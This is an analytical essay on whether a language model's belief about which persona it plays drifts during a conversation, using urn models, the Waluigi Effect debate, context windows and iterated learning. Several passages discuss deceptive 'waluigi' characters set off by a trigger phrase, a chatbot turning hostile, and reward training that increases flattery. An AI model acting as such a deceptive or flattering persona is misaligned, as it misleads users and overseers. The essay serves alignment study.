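With a power above 1, the leader's expected share rises. Pemantle describes how the economist W. Brian Arthur used such urns to explain why one technology can drive out another, as VHS did with Betamax. Early chance events decide the winner, so the better technology can lose. With a power below 1, early advantages disappear and the urn tends towards equal shares.

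Reinforcing the other colour even slightly also restores balance. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the share of red eventually approaches one half. Pemantle notes that many people find this counterintuitive.

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the family of urns in which the chance that the next ball is red depends only on the current share of red. The share tends to rise where the chance exceeds it and fall where the chance is lower. In one example, each new customer looks at three earlier purchases and buys the majority product with probability p, or the other product otherwise. Up to p = 5/6, the market tends towards an even split. Above that, the even split is unstable and a lasting majority forms. At p = 0.9, one product ends up with about 85% of the market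 and the other with 15%. In the Pólya urn, the chance always equals the share, so there is no value towards which the share tends to move.

A good Bayesian and a process that overreacts to its own output both settle on a single character or colour, but they can be told apart by how often the early leader wins. If a good Bayesian gives Hero a probability of 67%, Hero will win 67% of the time. When the power is 2 and the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red wins about 88% of runs, although it started with only 67% of the balls.

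## Must a good character eventually turn bad?

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that long conversations with a chatbot drift in one direction, towards a bad character. Commenters replied with the cancellation argument, and the dispute that followed was mainly about how much a model can remember.

Nardo calls the character that developers want a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after the Nintendo hero and his villainous counterpart. In the post's example, the prompt is a dialogue in which Bob tells Alice that he finds croissants terrible. Bob may mean it, or he may secretly love croissants and be saying what a tyrannical government wants to hear. A model trained on many novels gives some probability to both.

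The post argues that the second Bob should get a good deal of probability because forums that ban a topic tend to be ones where people raise it, and stories that introduce a hero tend to introduce the hero's opposite. These are claims about the prior, and an ideal Bayesian can have any prior.

Nardo makes a separate claim about drift. A waluigi is pretending to be a luigi, so every anti-croissant remark fits both, but if Bob ever declares his love for croissants, that fits only the waluigi and permanently rules out the luigi. Nardo concludes that each line carries some risk of collapse into the waluigi and none into the luigi, so a long enough conversation ends with the waluigi.

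### Counting the good lines

A commenter called leogao replied that a risk at every step doesn't add up to certainty unless the luigi had a prior probability of zero. Each good line is a little evidence for the luigi, so it lowers the risk at the next line. Vivek Hebbar supplied an example with numbers. Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each of them starts at 50%. After n turns of A and nothing else, Bayes' rule gives

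P(Waluigi | n A's) = ½ × (½)ⁿ / (½ + ½ × (½)ⁿ) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

The next turn is B with half that probability.

| Turns so far | Probability of Waluigi if all were A | Chance that the next turn is B | Share of all runs with a B by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 49.95% |

The last column approaches 50% but never passes it, because sampling turn by turn gives the same distribution of texts as drawing the speaker first, and half of those texts come from Luigi, who never writes a B.

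Nardo's argument depends on the premise that nothing is likely from a luigi and very unlikely from a waluigi. In this example, that is true of a single line but not of a series. Luigi is certain to write ten A's in a row, while Waluigi does so once in 1,024 attempts on average. After ten A's, another A would raise the probability of Luigi by only about 0.05 percentage points, while a B would lower it by 99.9 points. But the A is 2,049 times as likely as the B, so the expected change is zero.

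Nardo accepted this, writing "I think you might be right about the maths", but argued more narrowly that training would already have removed waluigis who slip half the time, leaving those who are deceptive from the start, each set off by a different phrase. If Waluigi slips less often, the collapse comes later but is no more common. If he writes a B only once in a hundred turns, it takes about 460 A's to bring his probability down to 1%, but a B still turns up in half of all runs. If he waits for a phrase that only a user would type, his A's are no evidence either way, and the proof doesn't cover this case because the phrase comes from outside the model.

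Nardo also withdrew the word "attractor" and described the asymmetry differently: belief in the luigi grows slowly and can reverse, while belief in the waluigi can jump to 100% in one token and stay there. This is correct, and a martingale can behave this way. Collapses therefore look more dramatic than recoveries, and anyone who searches transcripts for sudden changes of character will find them in only one direction, even when the average belief hasn't moved.

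### Is "good forever" one of the hypotheses?

Hebbar's result requires some positive probability for a speaker who writes A forever. TekhneMakre, another commenter, doubted that a language model's behaviour comes from a distribution over such lifelong characters. It might instead come from a distribution over rules for choosing the next action given the history, and a distribution that gives every possibility a positive probability in one form can give some possibilities zero probability in the other. For example, a model that always leaves a 1% chance of B keeps both A and B possible at every turn, but it gives 1,000 A's in a row a probability of only about 0.004%, and A forever a probability of zero.

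The Pólya urn lies between these two cases. If a reader starts out considering every rate of B equally likely, then after n A's in a row they expect a B next with probability 1/(n+2). This risk falls so slowly that a B is certain to come eventually, even though the reader updates perfectly. The probability that the first n turns are all A is 1/(n+1), which tends to zero.

One B isn't a collapse, though. In the urn, a run whose first B comes after a thousand A's will probably contain few B's afterwards, and the average share of B over all runs is still one half. To get a permanent collapse in every run, we would have to assume that every speaker can write a B and stays bad after writing one. Then all the speakers would be waluigis, and the probability of eventual collapse would already be 100% before the first turn. leogao had already set that case aside. TekhneMakre's doubt is a good reason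 to be unsure of the prior, but it isn't a reason to expect belief to drift in a particular direction.

It also matters less for conversations of ordinary length. Training texts are finite, so they can't determine whether a model predicts that a good character will stay good forever, but they can teach it how often a character who has behaved well for 200 turns misbehaves in the next 200.

### A model that forgets

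Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski defended Nardo's conclusion on different grounds. The calculation assumes that evidence for Luigi accumulates without limit, but a language model processes only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the model loses the oldest turns and the evidence in them. The probability of Waluigi then levels off at a small value instead of falling to zero, so Waluigi is certain to appear eventually if the conversation continues forever.

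Shlomi changed Hebbar's example so that Waluigi, after his first B, has no reason to pretend any more and writes B every time. With a window of ten turns, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1/1,025, because the window holds at most ten A's as evidence against him. A single B reduces the probability of Luigi to zero, and it stays at zero because the window contains only B's by the time the first one drops out.

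The collapse is slow. Once the window is full of A's, the risk per turn is 1 in 2,050.

| Turns | Runs that have collapsed, unlimited memory | Runs that have collapsed, ten-turn window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| 100 | 50% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.6% |

The general point has a formal version. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states, with each move depending only on the current state. Here the state is the text in the window. In a follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023), Nardo counts about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states for a window of 2,048 tokens. If the chain can reach some group of states from any state and, once there, can never leave, it ends up in that group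 with probability 1.

There can be several such groups. A window that contains nothing but zeros makes another zero overwhelmingly likely. When the model adds one and drops the oldest, its input is unchanged, even though the text a reader sees has grown from 5,000 zeros to 5,001. Because a luigi can also end in endless repetition, Nardo gave up the claim that the waluigi is inevitable.

*Remarks 1–18* also points out that belief is only approximately a martingale when the window is finite. Nardo's example is a full window that reads "311101011". The 3 is strong evidence against a source that writes only zeros and ones. But it is the oldest token and will drop out at the next step, so the probability of such a source will predictably rise.

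### What would a forgetful model learn?

Shlomi gets 1/1,025 from even prior odds and ten A's. This figure is right only if the model returns to the 50:50 prior for every window, as though each one opened a new text. Training on long texts would not teach a model to do that.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) points out that once someone has fitted a short-memory predictor to a body of text, the text influences what the predictor writes only through the fitted probabilities and the starting context. So the answer depends on how fitting sets the probability of a B after ten A's. Suppose the training texts are 1,000 turns long, half of them by Luigi and half by Shlomi's Waluigi. Each of Luigi's texts has 990 places where ten A's come before another turn. Waluigi can write ten A's in a row only at the start, before his first B. On average, he does so in one text out of 1,024,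 and each additional A halves that frequency, so his texts contain 1/512 such places each.

So after ten A's, the speaker is Waluigi about once in 507,000 cases, and the next turn is B about once in a million. The opening turns cause no problem because the window still reaches back to the start of the text. Sampling from this predictor for 1,000 turns gives a collapse in 50.0% of runs, the same as in the training texts. After 10,000 turns, ten times the length of the longest training text, the share is only 50.4%, even though nearly all the earlier turns are outside the window.

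It would collapse if it ran for millions of turns, so Demski's point about the infinite limit still holds. But the rate of collapse now depends on the length of the training texts, and longer texts would lower it further.

Hebbar's original Waluigi keeps choosing between A and B at random after his first B, so ten A's in a row can appear anywhere in his texts, and 1/1,025 is the correct figure for every window of ten A's. A collapse into this Waluigi isn't permanent, because the model sooner or later writes ten A's in a row while imitating him. The last B then leaves the window, and Luigi becomes the likelier speaker again. In the long run a quarter of the model's turns are B, as in the texts, and neither character gains on average.

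The drift in Shlomi's example therefore comes from combining a Waluigi who never goes back with a prior that is right only for one who does. A real model could make this mistake if developers trained it only on texts of eleven turns and then let it run for thousands. It would have learned exactly 1/1,025, and it would treat every full window as the start of a new text. Forgetting favours the bad character only when combined with a second fault, such as this mismatch between the lengths of the training texts and the conversation.

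### Learners who hear only the last speaker

Research on how languages change offers a more extreme case of forgetting. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyse a chain of learners. The first hears some utterances, infers which language they came from, and produces new utterances. Each later learner does the same, but hears only the previous learner's utterances. All the learners have the same prior over languages, update it by Bayes' rule, and sample a language from their posterior.

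The probability that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain starts with. The proof uses the same cancellation as the one for a model that reads its own text. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data is a single piece of information, while the prior acts again at every step. The utterances also approach the distribution the prior predicts, even if learners average over languages, as a language model would when predicting, instead of choosing one.

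Hero and Rogue can form a chain like this if each learner sees one turn and writes one turn. If Hero writes the first turn, the next learner settles on Hero with probability 58.3%, and the two after that do so with probabilities 51.4% and 50.2%. In the long run, about 60% of turns are warm, as the prior predicts. The chain keeps changing character for as long as it runs, so lock-in disappears.

Griffiths and Kalish also say that the result fails when the chain has a "sink", a state it can enter but not leave. If two languages had no utterances in common and nobody ever made an error, each would be a sink, and the chain would keep its first language forever. In Shlomi's example, only one of the two states is a sink.

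Real networks may not have perfect sinks. A commenter on *Remarks 1–18* observed that a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a waluigi can always switch back. Griffiths and Kalish show that, with two languages, the long-run share of one is the rate of switching into it divided by the sum of the rates in both directions. The same formula can be applied to two characters. If Luigi turns into Waluigi once in 2,050 turns and Waluigi turns back once in 100,000, Waluigi has 98% of the turns in the long run. If the two rates are equal, he has half. Nardo's observation that Bing never became polite again is evidence only about the rate of turning back, and a few short conversations can't show whether turning back is rare or impossible.

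A change in how learners choose a language can also push them in one direction. Suppose each learner adopts the most probable language instead of sampling one from the posterior. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, two languages agree about half of the objects people talk about, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the first language has a prior probability of 60%. Learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time. Learners who adopt the most probable language end up speaking it 95% of the time, and the result is the same for any prior between 50% and 95%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure rises to 99.9%. This fault favours whichever language had the higher prior, so a similar fault in a chatbot could push it towards the good character if that character had the higher prior.

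### Longer windows

The dispute dates from a time when users often ran out of context. In 2023 the largest version of GPT-4 had a 32,768-token context window. In August 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company Magic AI's announcement that it had trained a model with a 100-million-token window, enough for about 750 novels.

In Shlomi's example, every extra turn of memory roughly halves the lowest probability that Waluigi can reach. With a window of 100 turns, that minimum is about one in 10³⁰, even if the model wrongly resets to even odds for each window. A more careful Waluigi, who slips once in a hundred turns, takes longer to rule out: his probability is still 27% after 100 A's, but falls to 0.004% after 1,000. *Remarks 1–18* notes that a longer window also makes a character harder to dislodge, because a new turn has more evidence to overcome. This is true of both good and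 bad characters.

A model may use less of its context window than the nominal size suggests. One commenter on that post reported that recall gets worse as the context fills up, especially for material in the middle. Such a model might use its opening instructions and the last few turns well but lose most of the evidence from a thousand good turns in between. Whether it then drifts still depends on how long waluigis in its training texts usually behave well. If they rarely do so for that long, the length of the conversation, which the model can still detect, is enough evidence to keep it from returning to its opening prior.

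Whether the character drifts also depends on which text the program discards. Another commenter pointed out that a program can keep the start of the text and delete from the middle. The commenter imagined a special token that the model never writes itself and that guarantees a luigi for as long as it stays in the window. If the program deletes the oldest text first, the token eventually disappears and the drift can begin, but if it always keeps the token, the luigi is stable however long the conversation runs. A chatbot's hidden opening instructions play a similar role if they stay in the window, though they are weaker evidence than a token that guarantees a luigi.

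Limited memory is also a poor explanation for the cases that prompted the argument. In the thread under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, one participant remembered waluigis emerging sooner than the size of the context window would explain. The reply was that the examples of early collapse looked cherry-picked. If chatbots did collapse that early and more often than their priors allowed, forgetting was not the cause, because nothing had yet dropped out of the window.

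## Which drifts are compatible with perfect updating?

The proof shows that one quantity should stay constant, the average probability of each speaker over many runs. Other quantities can change predictably while that average stays constant, and many of them are easier to measure. A drift is evidence of a fault only if the quantity that drifted should have stayed constant.

### Most runs can move the same way

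When Hero starts at 90%, as in an earlier example, 76% of first turns are warm and raise that probability to 94.7%, while the other 24% are cold and lower it to 75%. Most runs therefore move towards Hero, and anyone who looked only at typical runs would report a drift. But a warm turn adds only 4.74 percentage points, while a cold one subtracts 15. Weighted by how often they occur, the gains and losses both come to 3.6 points (0.76 × 4.74 and 0.24 × 15), so the mean probability stays at 90%.

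In the long run, nine runs in ten settle on Hero, so the median probability of Hero rises from 90% to almost 100% while the mean stays at 90%.

A perfect updater can also lose confidence most of the time, provided that rarer but larger gains balance the losses. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) describes Haley, who has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and gaps, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can, so she starts with a confidence of ½ that there is a word. If there is one, she finds it half the time. A quarter of searches therefore succeed and raise her confidence to 1, while the other three quarters lower it to ⅓. Her average confidence after searching is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, the same as before.

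A small sample can miss the rare large moves that balance the common small ones. With Hero at 90%, ten runs have a 6% chance of all moving towards Hero on the first turn. If a villain starts at 1%, there is a 37% chance that he doesn't take over in any of 100 runs, in which case the measured average falls from 1% to roughly zero.

### Curved measures drift when belief does not

Both the odds and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) can drift even when the probability stays constant on average. A warm turn adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of Hero, and a cold turn subtracts ln 3, or 1.10. With Hero at 90%, a warm turn has probability 0.76 and a cold turn 0.24, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.76 × 0.69 − 0.24 × 1.10 = 0.26.

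| Starting probability of Hero | Average probability after one turn | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.31 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.02 |
| 90% | 90% | +0.26 |

The drift usually favours whichever character was already ahead, and it continues from turn to turn. Hero's text raises the log-odds of Hero by 0.33 per turn on average, and Rogue's lowers them by 0.38. Since Hero writes nine texts in ten, the average over all runs rises by 0.26 per turn and has risen by 5.3 after twenty turns. A graph of this average would be a straight, rising line, even though the average probability of Hero had not changed.

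Jensen's inequality gives the general rule. The average of a measure stays constant if the measure is a linear function of probability, rises or stays the same if its graph bends upwards, and falls or stays the same if its graph bends downwards. The graph of log-odds bends downwards for probabilities below one half and upwards for those above it.

This affects a common way of tracking personas in real models. Researchers find a direction in the network's activations that separates two characters, then measure how far along it the current activations lie. The average of this projection should stay constant if the projection is proportional to a character's probability, but drift as in the table if it is proportional to the log-odds. Log-odds would be a convenient scale for a network because separate pieces of evidence add up on it. In the toy networks that Shai and colleagues studied, a linear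 map recovered the probabilities, but in a large model, projection onto a direction found by comparing two characters' average activations is not guaranteed to be proportional to probability.

Cut-offs can also make the share of flagged conversations change when the average belief does not. Suppose a judge, usually another language model, flags any conversation in which Rogue looks more than 20% likely. If Hero starts at 90%, the judge flags nothing at first. It flags 24% of conversations after one turn, 7% after two and 16% after three, and the share eventually settles at 10%.

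A judge who scores each turn separately avoids the problem if the speakers' habits are constant. The average score of any turn is then a weighted average of the speakers' own average scores, with the starting probabilities as weights. This holds however the judge converts a turn into a number. A score for the whole conversation so far can drift, because it is more like a measure of accumulated evidence.

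Streaks can be misleading for a related reason. From even odds, the chance that any given turn is cold is 0.4. Four given turns are all cold 6.6% of the time, rather than the 2.6% expected if turns were independent, because Rogue produces such streaks far more often than Hero does. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, give an example with four components that each have a 10% chance of failing. If that rate is certain, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is still 10%, but joint failure is more than six times as common. The martingale condition fixes the average rate but not its spread, so a surplus of very cold conversations doesn't show that the average has moved.

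### When nine runs in ten end the same way

Suppose 90% of long conversations between two copies of a model end with the same character. An ideal Bayesian would produce this result if that character already had a probability of 90% after the opening prompt, but not if the probability started lower.

The first turn may not reveal that starting probability. In a modified version of the example, Hero and Rogue both open with the same courteous greeting, and Rogue starts at 90%. Every conversation begins politely, and nine in ten then settle into Rogue's habits. A reader would see a collapse, but the model assigned Rogue a 90% probability both before and after the greeting.

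If 90 of 100 runs end with one character, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the result casts doubt on a starting probability of 80% but not on one of 88%.

### Characters who change

So far Hero and Rogue have had fixed habits, but in real text, what people say and do also depends on where they are in the story or conversation. Stories build to a crisis, characters grow bitter or repent, and people who have finished talking thank each other and say goodbye. A model that predicts such text well will change its behaviour as the text goes on, even if it is certain from the start who is speaking.

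Suppose Hero's chance of a warm turn drops from 0.8 to 0.5 after ten turns, and Rogue's drops from 0.4 to 0.1. If the two personas start out equally likely, the average chance of a warm turn is 0.6 for the first ten turns and 0.3 after that, while the average probability of Hero stays at 50%. Someone tracking the tone would correctly find that it had become much colder, but the model has not, on average, moved towards Rogue.

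The prediction for the next turn should itself stay constant on average only if the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that order doesn't matter, or at least conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.). The c.i.d. condition can be written as a comparison between the next item and the one after it:

P(Xₙ₊₁ = a | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₂ = a | x₁, …, xₙ)

All later items therefore have that distribution too. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004) made the first systematic study of such sequences in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*. They note that the equivalence with the martingale property, mentioned earlier for repeated answers, holds for any sequence. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) uses the martingale property as an alternative definition.

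A model's present forecast for the turn after next is the prediction it will make after the next turn, averaged over everything it might write in that turn. The martingale property requires this average to equal the model's present forecast for the next turn, which is the c.i.d. condition. Hero and Rogue meet this condition if their habits are fixed, but not if their habits change after ten turns.

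Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but not every c.i.d. sequence is exchangeable. Berti and colleagues' example is the Pólya urn variant described earlier, in which the number of added balls changes. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and we add one ball of the drawn color after the first draw and two after the second. Red, blue, red then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/5 = 1/15, while blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/10. The order matters because the second draw adds more balls than the first, but the share of red is still a martingale. So a model that gives recent turns extra weight doesn't necessarily drift, although it can't be a mixture of speakers with fixed habits and independent turns.

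This is why tests on real models use coin tosses or repeated answers to one question. Falck and colleagues require the martingale property only for exchangeable data. Even then, the researcher assumes that the model should treat the items as exchangeable. Suppose a model has learned from people who invent coin tosses and avoid repeats, so that the side just shown comes up again with probability 0.3. After a head, it predicts a head on the next toss with probability 0.3, and a head on the toss after that with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. These probabilities differ, so the model fails the c.i.d. condition, as would any model that predicted these people's sequences correctly.

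### A martingale that no model can break

When speakers change over time, the forecast for "the next turn" may drift because it refers to a different turn each time, but the forecast for one particular event, such as "turn 50 is cold" or "the villain wins", cannot drift this way.

Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives the probability of a longer text, and Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, cite a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea by which any such set of next-step predictions fixes exactly one probability distribution over whole sequences. Under that distribution, every event E has a probability given the text so far, and

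Σₓ p(x | text) × P(E | text, x) = P(E | text)

This is just the law of total probability. It doesn't assume speakers, a prior or the use of Bayes' rule during training. A badly trained model satisfies it as exactly as a well-trained one, as long as the program samples from the model's unaltered predictions.

In the over-reinforcing urn described earlier, the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its count. The expected share of red rises from 66.7% to 70.0% after one draw, but the chance that red eventually wins doesn't change on average. It starts at 88.1% and becomes 97.6% if the first ball is red or 50% if it is blue, which averages to 88.1% (0.8 × 97.6% + 0.2 × 50%). If someone treats the share of red as an estimate of the chance that red will win, that estimate starts too low and drifts predictably towards red.

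The same applies to the nine conversations in ten. At the start, the probability that the model will end up as that character is 90%, because 90% of its own samples end that way. Only a separate measurement can contradict this number, however many conversations we watch. That measurement could be the model's answer when asked which character it is playing, a reading from its activations, or its prediction for the next turn combined with an assumption that the speakers' habits are fixed. If it gives 60% at the start but 90% of runs end with that character, then either the measurement is wrong or the model's behaviour doesn't follow from the belief being measured.

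Comparing a model's stories with real ones can reveal another kind of mismatch. If villains win in 10% of the stories in a large collection but in 30% of the stories a model writes in the same genre, the model predicts that genre poorly, though it may still be perfectly consistent with itself. Neither kind of mismatch shows that the model's probabilities over whole texts contradict one another, which is impossible.

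### More than one list of speakers

The automatic martingale concerns events in the text. Whether belief about a speaker drifts also depends on which speakers someone has listed, and the text alone doesn't determine that list. *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999) states that any process can be represented as a mixture of components in infinitely many ways.

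*Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997), an earlier version of their paper, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The obvious components are coins with different biases. But one could also treat the whole process as a single component, which leaves nothing to learn. At the other extreme, each endless sequence of heads and tails could be its own component, and no observer would ever finish learning which one they were seeing. All three descriptions give the same probabilities for the tosses.

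Jackson and colleagues propose two requirements for a natural list. Someone who watches for long enough should predict almost as well as someone who was told the component at the start. Someone who knows the component should gain nothing from the early history when forecasting the distant future. The coins meet both requirements, and so do Hero and Rogue. Under a condition that prevents new events with lasting effects from occurring forever, such a list exists and is unique, apart from differences that don't affect predictions about the distant future. A serial that kept introducing new characters with permanent influence could violate the condition.

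Lists that differ only in their early predictions can still imply different movements of belief. Jackson and colleagues describe a fair coin as a mixture of two "types", one with a 2/3 chance of heads on the first toss and the other with a 1/3 chance, both fair from then on. If the types start at even odds, a first head raises the probability of the first type to 2/3 without changing the forecast for any later toss.

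For persona drift, the choice of which speakers to list matters most when a character changes halfway. Suppose some novels have a kind narrator who turns cruel. One researcher lists a single speaker, the Fallen Hero, who writes the whole book. Another lists Hero and Rogue and lets Rogue replace Hero partway through. The two researchers' models can give identical probabilities for every page. Belief about who is speaking doesn't drift in the first model, but in the second, belief about who is speaking now shifts predictably towards Rogue because the speaker can change. Anyone who claims that a model "drifted to another persona" therefore has to specify which list they are using and whether it allows characters to develop.

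### Can a rational person expect to change their mind in one direction?

Dorst rejects the usual view, assumed so far, that a rational belief must not drift. He points out that people can often predict how their opinions will change. Before reading Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, he expected it to make him more optimistic about the economic system, and he expected Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century* to make him less so. Similarly, the philosopher G. A. Cohen, choosing between Harvard and Oxford in 1961, could predict from his choice what he would come to think about a disputed philosophical distinction. Dorst argues that some of these shifts are rational because evidence can be ambiguous, meaning that a rational person may be unsure what it is rational to conclude from it.

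He returns to Haley's word search. If she finds a word, she knows she should be certain. If she doesn't, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and the string may contain subtle hints that she can respond to without being sure she has noticed them. In his simple model, the rational response is as follows:

| What happens | Chance | Confidence without ambiguity | Confidence with ambiguity |
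|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The ambiguous column is never less accurate than the other and sometimes more accurate. Haley should prefer it, and Dorst proves that no set of bets can exploit it for a sure profit. But it raises her confidence on average, because she recognises evidence for a word more easily than evidence against one.

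If Haley does this for many independent coins, her average confidence in heads rises to about 58%, and she goes from 50% confident to nearly certain that more than half of them landed heads. Dorst concedes that this larger shift needs a weaker standard of rationality. An agent who fully trusts each update and is 90% confident that she will end up at least 90% confident of a claim must already be at least 81% confident of it. He therefore requires only that each step be expected to improve Haley's accuracy on the question she cares about, and he lets her forget the letters between searches.

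Dorst also tested the basic effect by showing one group a solvable string only if a coin had landed heads, and another group a solvable string only if it had landed tails. Afterwards, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Groups who saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but easy to interpret, moved apart significantly less. This supports the idea that ambiguity is a cause of real polarisation, but doesn't settle whether the participants were rational.

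*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong reply, objects that the model doesn't specify what Haley observes. If she can notice hints, she should have a prior over every combination of hints and words, and Bayes' rule then allows no foreseeable shift. If she can't track that many combinations, her beliefs may well drift, but the reply counts this as a failure of rationality. A commenter adds that someone who expects to be 52% confident of heads after the search should sell a contract on heads for 50 cents and one on tails, for delivery after the search, for 48 cents. The buyer would then pay 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar. This argument doesn't quite work, because the second contract's payout depends on the coin, not on Haley's later opinion. She now thinks tails is 50% likely, so she should ask 50 cents for that contract.

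The stronger objection is that Haley could learn the answer from her own confidence. In the ambiguous column, she reaches 2/3 only when there is a word, so if she could see that number and was sure it was the rational one, she would know there was a word. Dorst's model therefore needs her to doubt that her confidence is the one she ought to have. Standard Bayesian models exclude this doubt, and Dorst says he rejects them for that reason. He proves that without such doubt, any update an agent should trust obeys the martingale rule. The philosopher Bernhard Salow accepts this link but treats foreseeable polarisation as a reason to think that evidence is never ambiguous in this sense.

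The ideal Bayesian in the proof is on the standard side of this dispute because it reads every word exactly and knows how likely each speaker was to write it. A real network does limited computation on each token and may be closer to Haley's position. It might recognise an open insult immediately but only partly register the signs of a decent character. If it allowed correctly for what it tends to miss, as Haley does in the column without ambiguity, its belief would still not drift. If it responded as Haley does in the other column, the belief read from its activations could drift towards Rogue even though every update made it more accurate.

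## Which faults push belief in one direction?

The model's belief about its persona stays the same on average because the probability of the model writing a turn cancels with the denominator in Bayes' rule. This can fail if turns appear at frequencies that differ from the model's probabilities, or if the model gives a turn the wrong weight when reading it back.

### The drift formula

Suppose turns arrive with frequencies q(x), while the model updates as though they came from its own mixture p(x). The average posterior of speaker k is the sum of q(x) × P(k) × pₖ(x)/p(x) over all turns. Subtracting the prior gives the drift:

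Change in average belief in k = P(k) × [Σₓ q(x) × pₖ(x)/p(x) − 1]

If q equals p, the sum is 1 and the drift is zero. The ratio pₖ(x)/p(x) measures how likely turn x is under speaker k relative to the mixture, so belief drifts towards speakers whose typical turns occur more often under q than under p.

The same quantity equals Σₓ [q(x) − p(x)] × P(k | x), which is easier to use. If Hero and Rogue start at even odds, a warm turn raises belief in Hero to 66.7% and a cold turn lowers it to 25%. When warm turns arrive 70% of the time instead of the predicted 60%, average belief in Hero rises by 0.1 × (66.7 − 25) ≈ 4.2 points, from 50% to 54.2%. If warm turns are again ten points more common than predicted at the second turn, the average reaches 57.9%.

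An error causes no drift if it only swaps words that give the same evidence about the speaker. A model might write "glad" far too often and "happy" far too rarely, but if Hero and Rogue choose between these words in the same way, belief about the speaker doesn't change.

Given enough observations, a small mismatch between their source and the reader's hypotheses can lead every run to the same conclusion. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes how, when independent observations keep coming from a source that is not among the reader's hypotheses, belief concentrates on the hypothesis closest to that source in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the hypothesis's probability for it. With Hero and Rogue as the hypotheses, the reader eventually becomes certain of Hero if the source's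 warmth always stays above 61.3%, and of Rogue if it always stays below.

A source that writes warm turns exactly 60% of the time, regardless of earlier turns, is therefore on Rogue's side of the boundary. It causes no drift at the first turn, but the model's prediction changes after every turn, so the fixed rate stops matching it. The mismatch is so slight that Rogue needs thousands of turns to win reliably.

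### Text from another author

One message from a user who writes like Rogue lowers a 50% belief in Hero to 41.7% on average, as calculated earlier. This can happen even if the model is not at fault. If it predicts users as a group correctly, the effects of hostile and friendly users cancel out over all conversations. Average belief drifts when someone examines only the hostile users, or when the users differ from the people who wrote the training text. In both cases, it shifts only during the users' turns.

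The same evidence can also affect a model differently when the model is taking part in a conversation. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models favoured the person telling the story more when they talked with a simulated version of that person than when they only read the account. But the conversations also contained the models' own replies, which tended to be reassuring or sympathetic, so the bias could come from the user's presence or from the model reading its own sympathy. To separate these, an experimenter would have to keep the replies the same and change only who appears to have written them.

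### Changing what the model writes

Programs often alter a model's predictions before drawing from them. Lowering the temperature makes likely options even likelier. A temperature of 0.5, applied to whole turns, would raise the chance of a warm first turn from 60% to 69% and average belief in Hero to 53.8%. A program that draws two candidate turns and keeps a warm one if either is warm will write a warm turn 84% of the time, which raises average belief in Hero to 60%. These drifts disappear when the program returns to unaltered sampling.

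Training on reward can build a similar distortion into the model. In the earlier example, training on raters' preferences raised the chance of a warm turn to 95%. If the model still updates on warm turns as it did before that training, a single turn raises the probability of Hero from 50% to 64.6% on average.

Belief drifts toward the persona that uses the rewarded words most, even if the raters had a different character in mind. Suppose Hero flatters the user in 10% of turns and Rogue in 30%, so a model that considers them equally likely flatters in 20%. If raters like flattery and training doubles its rate to 40%, average belief in Rogue rises from 50% to 56.3% in one turn.

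Training may also change what the model infers from text, in which case its expected persona may not drift. If the model has learned that every character it might play is now usually warm, it will treat a warm turn as weak evidence of which character it is playing. If its new predictions and updates both come from the same mixture of characters, the updates still cancel on average.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) show how to detect when a model's output has moved away from human text. They gave models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program to continue. They then compared the entropy of each model's continuations with its log loss, the penalty used in training, on the human continuations. The two values would be equal for a model that matched human text perfectly.

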